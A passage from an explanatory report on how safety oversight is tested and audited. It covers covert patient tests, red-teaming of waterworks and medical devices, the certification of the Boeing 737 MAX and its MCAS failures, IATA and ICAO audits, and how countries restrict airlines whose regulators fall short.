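A department can share the details of a problem only with the people who need them to fix it, and still publish how many problems are open, how long they have been open and whether anyone has retested the repairs. Bumgardner, for example, told Congress in public how many recommendations TSA had completed and how many were still open, without revealing how any test worked.

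### Covert patients in clinics

A similar method can test doctors. A trained actor visits a clinic with rehearsed symptoms, and researchers compare what the doctor does with what a competent doctor should do. This is a covert test of ordinary work, since the actor isn't trying to defeat the clinic's defences.

Medical records can't easily replace actors posing as patients. A doctor's notes leave out the questions the doctor forgot to ask. Real patients also differ, so a clinic with poor results may have sicker patients. If every clinic sees an actor with the same story, researchers can compare them fairly. They can also send many actors to many clinics and work out how often doctors handle that case correctly, which is much closer to a failure rate than the result of smuggling a weapon through airport security. The method works only for illnesses an actor can fake, which excludes a broken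 leg because an X-ray would show that the bone is intact.

The actor also takes up an appointment that a sick person could have used, and may have to refuse an unnecessary injection or blood test. Researchers can limit the harm by getting an ethics committee's approval, keeping visits short, avoiding busy hours and agreeing on an excuse for refusing treatment. But they usually have no power over the clinics. If they publish a finding that half the doctors missed an obvious case of asthma, those doctors may never hear of it. Someone with authority, such as a health ministry or the clinic's owner, has to arrange the training and send the actors back afterwards.

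Medical devices with a network connection, such as pumps that give patients measured doses of a drug, need a real red team. The testers should attack a pump on a workbench, never one that is treating a patient. If they find a weakness, the maker has to correct the software and hospitals have to install the correction on every pump. A retest at the maker's laboratory won't show whether hospitals have installed it.

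### Waterworks

A waterworks is harder to test than an airport checkpoint because the test itself could do damage. A fake bomb that gets past a screener hurts nobody, but a tester who takes over the computers that run a treatment plant could accidentally cut off a town's water or change the dose of a chemical.

One safe option is to scan the internet for waterworks computers that strangers can reach, without breaking into any of them. Testers can cover hundreds of suppliers this way at little cost. But an exposed computer may control nothing important, and a supplier with no exposed computers may still have a careless employee who gives away a password.

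The other option is a testbed, a small working treatment plant that supplies nobody. Red teams can complete an attack there while engineers watch whether the alarms go off and whether the operators can regain control. The engineers can then change the defences and have the same team try again the next day, which would be reckless at a plant with customers. But a testbed is probably newer and tidier than the average waterworks, and it won't have a thirty-year-old pump controller that staff are afraid to alter or a tired operator working the night shift alone.

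A water supplier therefore needs both the testbed, to show which attacks are possible and which defences stop them, and an inspection of its real plant, to show whether it has those defences. Repairing the weaknesses may still be the hardest part. TSA, a large federal agency, took months to decide who was responsible for some of its weaknesses. A small town's waterworks may have no computer security staff, so a letter about a weakness will achieve little unless someone also pays for the repair and comes back to test it.

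## How are aircraft makers and airlines checked?

An airliner can't carry passengers until a government has approved its design, the factory that builds it and the finished aircraft. This checking involves few surprises, unlike covert tests at airport checkpoints. The manufacturer knows the rules years ahead and helps decide how it will show that it meets them. Its own employees do much of the checking on the regulator's behalf.

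### From a design to a finished aircraft

The FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX 10 on 20 October 2026, almost a decade after Boeing presented it at the Paris air show in 2017, according to KJZZ's *FAA clears the way for airlines* (2026).

The manufacturer and the FAA begin by agreeing on which requirements apply. A new design has to meet the latest rules, but a new version of an approved design can keep to older ones in some areas, such as parts that the changes don't affect. The Boeing 737 MAX descends from an aircraft that the FAA certified in 1967. After two of the first MAX aircraft crashed, the FAA asked a panel from its own staff, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities to review how it had certified the MAX's flight controls. The panel's report, *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (Joint Authorities Technical Review, 2019), describes the mixture of rules applied to the MAX, which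 dated from 1967, from Boeing's application in 2012 and from the years between.

The FAA and the manufacturer then agree on how the manufacturer will show that it meets each rule, for example by calculation, simulator tests or flight tests. The FAA publishes methods it already accepts. If the manufacturer wants to use a different one, the two can record their negotiation in an "issue paper", and the FAA must close every issue paper before it certifies the aircraft. This lets them handle technology that the writers of the rules did not foresee, as long as the FAA knows that the manufacturer is doing something new.

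Next, engineers analyse possible failures, including systems that act at the wrong moment, and classify each by its effect as minor, major, hazardous or catastrophic. Worse failures must be rarer, and the target for catastrophic ones is one in a billion flight hours. Flight tests show how the aircraft handles and whether some of the assumptions in the analysis hold. Boeing flew the MAX 10 for more than 2,000 hours on nearly 1,000 test flights, according to Military & Aerospace Electronics' *FAA certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10 as airlines prepare for deliveries* (2026). By the rule of three, 2,000 hours without a catastrophic failure only puts the rate below about one in 700 hours, so nearly all the confidence about rare failures has to come from the analysis.

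If the FAA accepts the evidence, it issues a type certificate, or an amended one for a new version of an existing design. The certificate covers only the design, so the manufacturer also needs approval to build the aircraft. *US FAA certifies 737 MAX 10* (CAPA, 2026) reports that the FAA updated Boeing's production authorisation along with the type certificate. Opening another assembly line brings more checks. *Boeing clears key regulatory hurdle* (Johnsson and Ostrower, November 2026) reported that Boeing still had to complete an FAA audit before it could deliver aircraft from its new 737 line.

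Finally, each aircraft needs its own airworthiness certificate, which confirms that it matches the approved design and is safe to fly.

### How much checking does software need?

Since nobody can measure very low failure rates in software, aviation authorities require stricter checking where a failure could do more harm. The FAA accepts DO-178C, a standard from the US aviation standards body RTCA, as a way to show compliance. The standard has five levels, and the hazard analysis determines which one applies. The levels differ partly in how thoroughly the tests must exercise the program's code.

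| Level | Worst result of a failure | What the tests must exercise |
|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic | Every condition in a decision, showing that it can change the outcome by itself |
| B | Hazardous | Every decision, with each possible outcome |
| C | Major | Every statement in the code |
| D | Minor | The requirements, with no set coverage of the code |
| E | No effect on safety | Nothing under this standard |

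Suppose a program sounds a warning if the aircraft is slow and its flaps are up. At level C, the testers only have to trigger the warning once. At level B, they also need a case in which it stays silent. At level A, they have to show that changing the speed alone can silence it, and that changing the flaps alone can too. The stricter levels also require more of the checks to be done by someone who didn't do the work.

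If engineers classify a dangerous failure as minor in the hazard analysis, the software will get too little checking. Even the tests at level A can't catch a mistake in the requirements.

A recent fault in the 737 MAX's software shows how much the classification matters. In late September 2026, the FAA paused its work on the MAX 10 because an update had introduced a bug in the flight management system. When pilots broke off a landing, the software could drop out of its vertical navigation mode into a simpler way of controlling the aircraft's pitch. According to Le Journal de l'Aviation's *La FAA estime que le défaut logiciel n'empêche pas la certification* (2026), the FAA's experts concluded that this gave pilots more work but left them in control, so it was no reason to withhold approval. They may well be right, but their judgement depends on how pilots respond to the unexpected, which Boeing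 misjudged on the first MAX.

### Why regulators delegate

US law allows the FAA to delegate tests, inspections and approvals to qualified people outside government. At Boeing, a company unit does this work on the FAA's behalf, under a programme called Organization Designation Authorization (ODA). Boeing pays the unit's staff, who are supposed to make decisions without pressure from the rest of the company.

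Most aviation authorities delegate some certification work, because the people who understand a new aircraft best usually work for its manufacturer and because delegating saves a lot of labour. When the Joint Authorities Technical Review looked at Boeing, the company's unit for delegated work had about 1,500 people, while the FAA office that oversaw it had 45. Only 24 of the 45 were engineers, and they had to audit Boeing's unit and also make the decisions the FAA had kept for itself. The office assigned two technical staff to each Boeing aircraft programme, some of them new engineers with little certification experience.

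Delegation should free the regulator's few engineers to concentrate on whatever is new or dangerous, but they depend on the manufacturer for much of the information they need to identify it.

### What MCAS did

The 737 MAX's new engines and other changes affected how it handled, and it risked failing the FAA's handling rules in steadily tightening turns at high speed. To meet the rules, Boeing added the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), a function in the flight control computer. When an angle-of-attack sensor showed the nose pointing too far above the oncoming air, MCAS moved the horizontal stabiliser, a large surface at the tail, to push the nose down. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS used only one at a time.

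During flight tests, Boeing found that the aircraft also behaved unacceptably as it approached a stall at low speed. Boeing extended MCAS to cover this, which turned what the panel's chairman called a "relatively benign system" into a much more aggressive one. Boeing had based its safety analysis on revision C of the software requirements, which contained only high-speed values. Revision D added the low-speed values, and the FAA certified the aircraft with revision E. The panel found no documented safety analysis of MCAS after revision C. Boeing had decided that high speed was the critical case and saw no need for another analysis.

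### Why nobody assessed the whole function

Boeing's engineers did not consider MCAS new, partly because a version already flew on a military tanker. They also produced many of the MAX's certification documents by revising those for the previous 737, so the description of MCAS was scattered across several documents. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found no safety assessment that covered the sensor, the software and the pilots together.

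The rule for new versions of old aircraft made this easier to miss. Boeing had to examine each change and the areas that the change affected. The angle-of-attack sensor was the same as before and MCAS did not affect it, so the review did not cover the sensor, even though the sensor affected MCAS. The panel recommended that manufacturers also examine anything that could affect a change.

Boeing had also analysed what would happen if one sensor stopped working while the other gave a false reading, and rated this combination catastrophic. It did not update the analysis when it added MCAS, because the worst case was already as bad as it could be. This reasoning overlooked single faults. MCAS had made one false reading potentially deadly, and one false reading is far more likely than two simultaneous faults.

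Boeing's assumptions about how pilots would respond were another weak point. FAA guidance told test pilots, who know which fault is coming, to allow about one second to notice a malfunction and three more before reacting. Boeing designed MCAS on the assumption that pilots would respond within these four seconds. MCAS moved the stabiliser by 0.27 degrees a second, so the stabiliser would move only about 1.1 degrees (0.27 × 4) before the pilot intervened. The panel found no studies to support the four seconds, and a NASA study had found that airline pilots responded much more slowly. Boeing also assumed that repeated activations would be no worse than one, because the pilots would undo each before the next.

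Boeing classified a false activation of MCAS as hazardous, so its probability could be no more than one in 10 million. To meet that limit, Boeing multiplied the system's probability of failure by a one-in-1,000 chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its operating range, which allowed the system itself to fail as often as once in 10,000. The panel objected that the one-in-1,000 figure was meant for choosing flight tests and that using it this way was not standard practice.

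### Two crashes

On 28 October 2018, a newly fitted sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX gave false readings, and MCAS began pushing the nose down. A third pilot riding in the cockpit recognised the problem and told the crew to cut electric power to the stabiliser. They landed safely in Jakarta. The captain reported several warnings in the maintenance log but did not mention that cutting this power had saved the flight.

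A different crew took off in the same aircraft the next day. MCAS activated more than 20 times before the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people aboard. On 10 March 2019, another false reading triggered MCAS four times on an Ethiopian Airlines flight, which crashed six minutes after take-off and killed 157 people. This account comes from *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure wrote after an 18-month investigation.

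The pilots had little chance to learn about MCAS beforehand because its description was removed from the draft operating manual during certification. The removal also left the FAA board that decided what training pilots needed without a full understanding of MCAS.

### Was delegation to blame?

The FAA had at first reserved review of the safety documents on MCAS for its own engineers, then delegated it to Boeing's unit. Some FAA staff had heard about the function, but the Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that they could not have learned from the certification documents what its inputs were or how far it could move the stabiliser. The panel thought that if the staff had known these details, they would probably have demanded an issue paper, because MCAS used the stabiliser in a way the rules were not written to cover. That would likely have revealed that the stabiliser could overpower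 the elevator, the surface that pilots use to raise the nose.

Boeing had made it difficult for its own staff to raise the alarm. The panel found signs of undue pressure on the Boeing engineers who acted for the FAA, and the FAA's own interviews with them had already led to a formal finding. Engineers had to try to solve problems inside Boeing's unit before involving the FAA's experts. They could contact the FAA directly about some technical questions, but had to give the unit a summary of the conversation. The panel did not say how many engineers felt pressure, and it did not show that pressure led anyone to approve MCAS.

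The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure blamed Boeing for its faulty assumptions and lack of openness, and the FAA for "grossly insufficient oversight" and for growing too close to the company. The panel was more restrained, concluding that even extensive delegation does not in itself compromise safety if the regulator stays engaged, but that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to judge Boeing's work independently.

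Most of the panel's members came from aviation authorities, which had some interest in defending delegation because most of them use it. But the panel's conclusion fits the evidence. If FAA engineers had kept the job of reviewing the MCAS documents, they would still have missed the most important details, because the documents left them out. They needed to question Boeing early and follow the design as it changed, which 24 engineers could hardly do for every Boeing aircraft.

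Boeing and the FAA suggested that the 737 MAX's certification had followed the rules. The committee replied that if a model that complied with the rules could crash twice in five months, the rules needed fixing. In December 2020, Congress passed a reform law that requires manufacturers to document their safety assessments more fully and pay more attention to how pilots behave. The MAX 10, which has an improved angle-of-attack system, is the first airliner the FAA has certified under all of the law's requirements.

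### The door plug and the return of delegation

The next serious failure was in manufacturing. In January 2024, a panel that filled an unused door opening blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight. Four bolts were missing, according to Aviación al Día (2025), which also reports that Mike Whitaker, then head of the FAA, called the agency's earlier oversight "too lenient". He ordered Boeing to produce a plan to improve safety and quality. The FAA also limited MAX production to 38 aircraft a month (Aero Corner, *FAA Will Let Boeing Resume Certifying Its Own 737 MAX and 787*, 2026).

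The aircraft was only a few months old, and the FAA had stopped letting Boeing issue airworthiness certificates for the MAX in 2019, so the agency's own staff had certified it. Delegation of the final check therefore can't explain this accident. An inspector looking over a finished aircraft can't see that bolts are missing behind a cabin wall. Someone has to check the work while the wall is still open, or at least check the records of who removed the bolts and who put them back.

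The FAA has since returned the final check to Boeing in stages. According to View from the Wing's blog post *FAA Gives Boeing Back The Power*, the transport department's inspector general found no objective criteria behind an earlier attempt in 2023, when inspectors were finding more problems with the 737. From September 2025, Boeing and the FAA issued certificates for the MAX and the larger 787 in alternate weeks. After eight months, FAA (2026) reported "comparable production quality findings" from both, and from 20 July 2026 the agency let Boeing issue all the certificates.

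Alternating weeks was a sensible way to compare the two sets of inspectors, and much better than relying on Boeing's assurances. But the announcement included no figures, and Boeing's inspectors knew that their authority depended on the result. Similar findings could also mean that both sets missed the same faults. The better argument for the change is that it frees FAA staff to watch critical stages of assembly, which FAA (2025) gave as a benefit of the first, partial return. Meanwhile, the inspector general is examining how the FAA oversees Boeing, other manufacturers and their suppliers, according to *US-Verkehrsministerium lässt FAA-Aufsicht über Boeing untersuchen*.

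### Do audits make airlines safer?

Each airline must hold an operating certificate from its own government, and many also go through the IATA Operational Safety Audit (IOSA). Auditors compare an airline's manuals, records and daily work with common standards for areas such as flight operations, maintenance and ground handling. The airline must correct any failings before it can join a public registry, and must pass further audits to stay on it. Other airlines can check the registry before they sell seats on its flights, so they don't each have to send their own auditors. IATA is a trade association for airlines, so it is less independent of them than a regulator should be.

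Registered airlines had 62% fewer accidents per flight than other airlines in 2025. IATA's *2025 Full Year Accident Update* (2026) counts 51 accidents on 38.7 million flights that year. Registered airlines had 30 accidents on roughly 30.5 million flights, or 0.98 per million, while other airlines had 21 on roughly 8.2 million, or 2.55 per million.

With so few accidents, some of this difference could be luck. If accidents happen independently, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is about √(1/30 + 1/21), or 0.285. Dividing and multiplying the ratio by e^(1.96 × 0.285), or about 1.75, gives a 95% interval of 0.22 to 0.67, so luck alone is an unlikely explanation.

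But the comparison can't show that the audits prevented accidents, because the airlines on the registry were probably safer to begin with. Experienced crews and money for maintenance make the audit easier to pass, and would probably reduce accidents even without it. An airline that expects to fail may never apply. IATA also reports that all of its members that can take the audit are on the registry, and IATA's members include most of the world's large, established airlines.

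Unregistered airlines also make more use of turboprops, mostly small propeller aircraft, which had 4.08 accidents per million flights in 2025, against 1.03 for jets. Suppose that unregistered airlines made all of the world's roughly 3.7 million turboprop flights, and that the audit made no difference, so every airline had the average accident rate for each type of aircraft. Registered airlines would then have 1.03 accidents per million flights and the others about 2.39, a ratio of 0.43, which is close to the actual ratio.

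This is an extreme case, because registered airlines fly turboprops too. Between 2021 and 2025, IATA members had 1.16 turboprop accidents per million flights, while the average for all airlines was 3.70, so the type of aircraft can't explain the whole difference. Where airlines fly probably matters as well, since African airlines had 7.86 accidents per million flights in 2025 and those in North Asia had 0.16. Runways, weather and government oversight differ between regions, and auditing an airline doesn't change them.

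IATA counts any accident that causes major damage, and only eight of these 51 were fatal. Its measure of fatality risk, which reflects the share of people aboard who die, varies widely from year to year. For unregistered airlines it was zero in 2024, lower than for registered ones, and 0.45 per million flights in 2025. Someone who looked only at fatality risk in 2024 could conclude that the audit made flying more dangerous.

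Researchers could learn more by following airlines before and after their first audit and comparing them with similar airlines that had not yet been audited. At one accident per million flights, an airline that makes 100,000 flights a year would average one accident a decade, so a study would have to cover many airlines for many years to detect even a large improvement.

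## How do countries check each other's aviation oversight?

An airline's own government licenses its pilots, approves its maintenance and issues its certificates. If that government is careless, every country where the airline lands shares the risk. ICAO therefore audits the regulators of nearly all its member states. The United States and the European Union also make their own assessments and restrict airlines from countries that fall short.

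### What countries promised in 1944

Annexes to the Chicago Convention set the minimum standards that a country's certificates must meet for other countries to accept them. A country may depart from a standard, but it must tell ICAO how its own rules differ so that other countries know what its certificates mean.

ICAO (2025) told its members in a working paper that more than 40% of them had shortcomings in how they identify differences from its standards. More than 80% had shortcomings in how they handle significant differences, which countries are supposed to publish for pilots and airlines. A foreign official who finds no declared difference therefore can't safely conclude that none exists.

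When an airline buys a foreign-designed aircraft, its government also needs grounds for approving the design. Under bilateral agreements between countries with large aircraft industries, the authority in the manufacturer's country does the main certification. The importing authority then validates the result, concentrating on novel features and on rules that differ between the two countries. It therefore examines much less of the aircraft than the first authority did.

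### An audit of a government

ICAO launched its safety oversight audits in 1999. The auditors examine how a government supervises aviation; they don't certify airlines or aircraft. ICAO's *Report on the Universal Safety Oversight Audit Programme Continuous Monitoring Approach* explains that ICAO chooses countries partly by risk, looking at earlier results, the amount of air traffic and progress on known problems. Its auditors then work through a list of protocol questions, 790 of them in the edition used from 2022 to 2024. For example, they might check whether the regulator has enough qualified inspectors, or whether it acts when an airline leaves a fault uncorrected.

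Each question belongs to one of eight critical elements, the basic parts of a country's oversight system. The table gives ICAO's average scores for 159 countries.

| Critical element | What the country needs | 2014 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviation law | A law that gives inspectors access to aircraft, premises and records | 73.9% | 78.3% |
| Regulations | Detailed rules that follow ICAO's standards | 65.8% | 74.9% |
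| State system | An authority with enough staff and money | 60.8% | 72.6% |
| Technical staff | Minimum qualifications and training for inspectors | 48.5% | 63.2% |
| Guidance | Manuals, tools and safety information | 63.8% | 71.7% |
| Licensing and approval | Checks before a person or company may operate | 69.4% | 74.0% |
| Surveillance | Continuing inspections afterwards | 58.6% | 63.1% |
| Resolving safety issues | Action to correct the faults that inspectors find | 55.1% | 57.1% |

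If the auditors can't get enough evidence that a country complies, they mark the question "not satisfactory" and issue a finding. The country draws up a corrective action plan, carries it out and submits evidence. ICAO can check a new law or written procedure from its headquarters, but it sends experts on a validation mission to check changes in what inspectors do. It closes a finding only when the country has corrected every deficiency in it, and then raises the country's published score.

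Every applicable question counts equally towards this percentage, the country's effective implementation (EI), so an outdated manual can lower a country's score as much as a failure to inspect its airlines. ICAO partly makes up for this by separately scoring the priority questions, which matter most to safety in flight. It also declares a "significant safety concern" when it finds a particularly serious problem. At the end of 2024, nine of these concerns were still open, in Bhutan, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Ecuador, Liberia, Russia and Zimbabwe.

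Countries have improved much more at preparing for oversight than at carrying it out. Between 2014 and 2024, the average score rose by 9.6 percentage points across the first five elements in the table, but by only 3.7 points across the last three. A government can copy much of a model regulation from another country, but to make an airline correct a fault, it needs experienced inspectors and ministers who will support them when they ground an aircraft.

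### The scores at the end of 2024

ICAO had audited 187 of its 193 members by the end of 2024, and their average EI was 67.71%. Of the 187, 133 scored 60% or more. Accident investigation had the lowest average of any subject, at 56.05%. More than 45% of countries could not show that they were able to recruit and keep enough qualified technical staff, who can often earn more at an airline.

Many of these scores are old. ICAO carried out 36 full audits in three years, and at that rate it would need about 16 years to audit all 187 countries. Governments also had ICAO postpone ten of its safety activities between 2022 and 2024, and many requests came too late for the auditors to prepare a visit to another country instead. ICAO now asks for at least 120 days' notice. Some governments probably had good reasons for the delay, but one that expects a poor result has a motive to wait. If a country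 keeps putting off its audit, ICAO can formally demand information from it and eventually declare a significant safety concern.

Postponement is a bigger problem in ICAO's separate audits of aviation security, which deal with threats such as bombs and hijackings. From 2022 to 2024, governments asked to postpone about 30% of these audits, and ICAO completed 84, some of them only on paper. Countries averaged 72.01% for security oversight, but only 55.60% for quality control, the part that includes governments' own security tests and inspections. About 48% of the audited countries had not made sure that all passenger and baggage screeners were certified. ICAO publicly names the countries with significant safety concerns, but it lists the 11 with unresolved security concerns only on a secure portal.

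### Nigeria's rise and Costa Rica's fall

Nigeria scored 70% in a full audit in 2023. According to Premium Times, its regulator analysed the causes of the findings, drew up corrective plans and announced a score of 91.4% after a validation mission in April 2026, though ICAO had yet to confirm the new figure. The newspaper La Nación reported that Costa Rica's score fell from 89.7% in 2017 to 61.9% after an audit in late 2025. Its score for licensing pilots and other personnel fell from 91.3% to 39.24%, and its score for the organisation of its aviation authority fell from 100% to 54.5%.

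The two changes are not quite comparable. A validation mission revisits problems the country says it has fixed, so the score can hardly go down. A full audit also covers questions the country passed years ago, and it can reveal that inspectors have left or rules are out of date. Costa Rica may also have faced a harder audit, because ICAO introduced a new edition of its questions in July 2025. That could explain some of the fall, but probably not a loss of 52 points in licensing.

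ICAO's figures for 2022 to 2024 suggest that many countries' oversight worsens between audits. Scores rose in 25 cases, by an average of 11.16 points, and fell in 17, by an average of 16.98, so the gains and losses nearly cancel out in total. A country that has just corrected the problems an audit found probably scores higher than it will a few years later, so the date of a published score matters to anyone relying on it.

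### Did the audits reduce fatal accidents?

ICAO thinks its audits have made flying safer. As evidence, it compares the number of fatal accidents since the audit programme began with the number there would have been if the ratio of fatal accidents to traffic had stayed at its lowest level between 1975 and 1999. The projected number rises as traffic grows, while the actual number has fallen.

The fall is real, but the comparison can't show that audits caused it. The projection assumes that without new efforts flying would never have become safer than in the best year before 2000. Manufacturers and airlines were already making it safer, with more reliable engines, better training and instruments that warn pilots about high ground. If the accident rate had fallen by 4% a year without audits, after 25 years it would be at 36% of its starting level. Even if traffic had grown two and a half times,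 there would be 10% fewer accidents than at the start.

ICAO credits "several initiatives and efforts" by governments, the industry and its own staff, including the audits. In the same paper, it makes the much stronger claim that the openness the audits created has been "instrumental" in making aviation the safest form of transport.

As with the audits of airlines, a better test would follow many countries for years and compare those that fixed the problems auditors found with similar countries that did not. Researchers would also have to account for other safety improvements, since a government that can afford to fix its regulator may also be improving its runways and radar. Audits probably help, because they find problems that plainly matter, such as missing inspectors and unenforced rules, but nobody knows how many accidents they have prevented.

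### What happens to a country that fails?

ICAO can't fine a country or ban its airlines, so the consequences come from other governments. The FAA has its own programme for assessing the regulators of countries whose airlines fly to the United States or sell seats on US airlines' flights. According to the FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program*, the agency uses ICAO's eight critical elements to assess the country, not the individual airline.

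The FAA sorts countries into two categories instead of giving them percentages. FAA's *IASA Results Definitions* puts a country that meets ICAO's standards in Category 1 and a country with a serious deficiency, such as a lack of trained staff, in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country that already fly to the United States may continue under closer FAA surveillance, but they can't expand or change their services with their own aircraft. Those that don't yet fly there can't start. This penalty is easier to use than a complete ban, which would do so much damage that the FAA might hesitate to impose it. But it is a little inconsistent, because existing flights continue under a regulator considered too weak to oversee new ones.

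The FAA and ICAO can reach very different conclusions about the same country. Costa Rica still had an ICAO score of 89.7% when the FAA assessed it in October 2018, according to the Flight Safety Foundation, and the FAA moved it to Category 2 the following year. A country can have a high average score despite a serious weakness in one area, and the FAA can downgrade it for that weakness alone.

Mexico has lost its Category 1 rating twice, in 2010 and 2021. El Economista's *Falta de vigilancia y capacitación, desafíos de la AFAC* (2022) described the 2021 findings. The Mexican regulator could not ensure that airlines and repair shops stayed safe after it approved them. Nobody supervised the people who tested pilots' and air traffic controllers' English, and inspectors earned far less than qualified staff in the industry. Mexico's airlines could not open new routes to the United States for more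 than two years, until the country regained Category 1 in 2023.

The FAA assessed Mexico again in August 2026. La Razón's *Auditoría de FAA arroja 21 observaciones de seguridad* (2026) reported in October that the FAA had reviewed 339 items and made 21 findings, about outdated rules and manuals and about inspection, training and staffing. By early December, the transport ministry put the number at 19. It told reporters that the most sensitive findings concerned money, technical staff and training, the same problems earlier audits had found, according to Infobae's *México reconoce observaciones “sensibles” hechas por la FAA al sector aeronáutico* (2026). Mexico planned to respond on 16 December, and the FAA is due to announce the result in February 2027.

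Mexico's aviation regulator can rewrite a manual by itself, but it can't set its own budget. Infobae's *Aviación mexicana enfrenta el reto de solventar las observaciones* (2026) reported that the government's draft budget for 2027 gave the regulator 175.5 million pesos, 73.3% less than in 2026. The transport minister later said that up to 1.4 billion pesos was available, but that the finance ministry would release it only as the regulator hired specialists. The best argument for penalties that hurt airlines may be that the loss of new routes to the United States gives a finance ministry a much stronger reason to pay for inspectors than an audit report does.

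The threat of a penalty can also make a government more secretive. Mexico's regulator sealed its papers on the FAA's assessments for five years, citing national security. El Financiero's *¿Categoría 1 aérea en riesgo?* (2026) reports that the regulator had released the same kind of documents unredacted during the previous assessment. The ministry said the American side had asked for confidentiality this time. Either way, Mexicans can't check whether their government has fixed the problems.

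Meanwhile, in a separate dispute over commercial rights under the US-Mexico air services agreement, the US transport department had stopped Mexican airlines from opening new flights from Mexico City's two main international airports. It lifted this restriction only in October 2026. A Category 2 rating would restrict the same airlines in much the same way, so some Mexicans will probably suspect that the safety assessment is a bargaining tool too.

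The European Union goes further than the FAA by banning airlines outright. Its list dates from 2006, and the European Commission updates it on the advice of a committee that normally meets two or three times a year. The Brussels Times' *Algeria ban contrasts with Kyrgyzstan progress in EU air safety update* (2026) counted 154 banned airlines in June 2026. Of these, 126 came from 16 countries with inadequate oversight, 22 came from Russia, and the other six were banned for their own safety deficiencies. The total was still 154 in November, according to KT Press' *All Tanzanian, Congolese Airlines Banned From EU Skies* (2026).

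A ban on a whole country covers every airline that its regulator certifies, however good the airline is. A certificate from a regulator that the EU doesn't trust is little evidence that an airline is safe, even if the ban seems unfair to a careful airline in Tanzania, whose carriers the EU banned in 2025. The EU can exempt individual airlines, and it allows two Angolan airlines to fly while banning the rest.

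A ban can lead to reform, though this can take decades. The EU removed Kyrgyzstan's airlines from its list of banned airlines in June 2026, after 20 years. ch-aviation reported that the Kyrgyz regulator had recently suspended the certificates of five airlines, leaving seven, as part of its effort to end the ban. The ban gave the regulator, which had been unwilling or unable to act against weak airlines, a reason to do so.

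Several authorities may audit the same country within a few years. ICAO audited Mexico in 2024, two years before the FAA did. In 2022 and 2023, ICAO and other organisations discussed a joint system for sharing their audit information, but they dropped the idea because of legal and technical difficulties and kept sharing information in pairs. The duplication wastes some effort, but a second audit is useful because the first can be far off, as ICAO's high score for Costa Rica may have been.

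### Investigating accidents without assigning blame

Countries also check one another's work after a crash. Annex 13 to the Chicago Convention normally puts the country where the accident happened in charge of the investigation. The country where the aircraft is registered, the country that licenses the airline, and the countries where the aircraft was designed and built may each send a representative, who can bring advisers from the airline or the manufacturer. These countries can examine the wreckage, hear the evidence and comment on the draft report. If the investigators reject a comment, the country that made it can ask them to attach it to the final report.

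When the Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed in 2019, Ethiopia led the investigation, French investigators read out the flight recorders, and American investigators took part because Boeing designed and built the aircraft. The Americans later agreed that MCAS played a central part, but publicly objected that Ethiopia's final report paid too little attention to how the crew responded. Each country had an interest in its own version, since the airline was Ethiopian and the manufacturer American, but outsiders can read both.

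Under Annex 13, the only purpose of an investigation is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame or liability. A mechanic who expects investigators to pass his words to a prosecutor may not mention a bolt he forgot, and other mechanics could then make the same mistake. The annex therefore restricts the release of witness statements and cockpit recordings. Police and courts can still hold their own inquiries, and bereaved families often want them to, but these inquiries are supposed to stay separate from the safety investigation.

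ICAO reported that over half of countries lack the laws and structures to protect their accident investigators from interference by courts or aviation regulators. An investigator who works for the regulator may have to say that a colleague approved something dangerous. Fewer than 46% of countries ensure that investigators publish their final reports within 12 months.

### Learning from near misses

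Fatal accidents are now so rare that investigators can't learn enough from them alone. A serious incident, such as two aircraft almost colliding, may have the same causes as a fatal accident, and the crew may survive to explain it. But only 38% of countries ensure that investigators look into serious incidents effectively, partly because many incidents go unreported.

In 1974, a TWA airliner flew into a mountain in Virginia on its way to land near Washington, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

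The FAA responded by setting up a confidential reporting system for pilots, controllers and others. It soon handed the system to NASA, because pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA removes names and other identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA generally won't penalise someone for unintentionally breaking a rule if they report it within ten days, though this protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents.

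These reports are good at revealing hazards, but they can't show how common those hazards are. If reports of confusing runway signs double, the signs may have become worse, or pilots may have become more willing to report them. The reports also depend on what the crew thinks to include. The Lion Air captain who landed safely the day before the first 737 MAX crash reported a problem but left out the step that had saved the aircraft.

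### Who grounded the 737 MAX first?

Countries usually wait for the authority that certified an aircraft's design to decide whether it is still safe to fly. After the second 737 MAX crash, on 10 March 2019, other countries grounded the aircraft before the FAA, which had certified it. China and Indonesia did so on 11 March. Singapore, Australia, Britain and the EU followed the next day, while the FAA still insisted it had no basis for a grounding. Canada grounded the aircraft on 13 March, citing satellite data that suggested the two crashes were similar. The United States grounded it later that day, citing satellite data and new evidence from the crash site.

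The regulators that grounded the aircraft before the FAA did had the better argument, because waiting a week to ground a dangerous aircraft risked a third crash, which would have been worse than the money lost by grounding a safe one for a week. The FAA could say that it had waited for evidence, while the others acted on little more than two crashes of a new model in five months. China and the EU also had manufacturers that competed with Boeing or hoped to, but Australia and Singapore did not, and they reached the same conclusion.

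Foreign regulators made their own decisions about the MAX after the FAA cleared it to fly again in November 2020. EASA, the EU's regulator, did its own review and test flights before clearing the plane in January 2021, and China's regulator waited until December 2021. EASA also said it would examine later Boeing designs more closely itself, which brings back some of the repeated work that bilateral agreements were meant to avoid.

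## How are medicines and medical devices checked across borders?

An American pharmacy may sell tablets that an Indian factory made from a Chinese active ingredient. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has to decide whether the drug works and whether both foreign factories make it properly. Medicines regulators delegate less than aviation authorities do, and the larger ones send their own inspectors around the world. But for medical devices such as artificial hips and breast implants, the European Union leaves much of the checking to private firms.

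### From the laboratory to approval

A company first tests a new drug on cells and animals, looking for signs that it works and for the dose at which it becomes harmful. In the United States, the company then sends the FDA its results and a plan for human trials, which it can begin after 30 days unless the agency objects. An ethics committee must also approve the plan.

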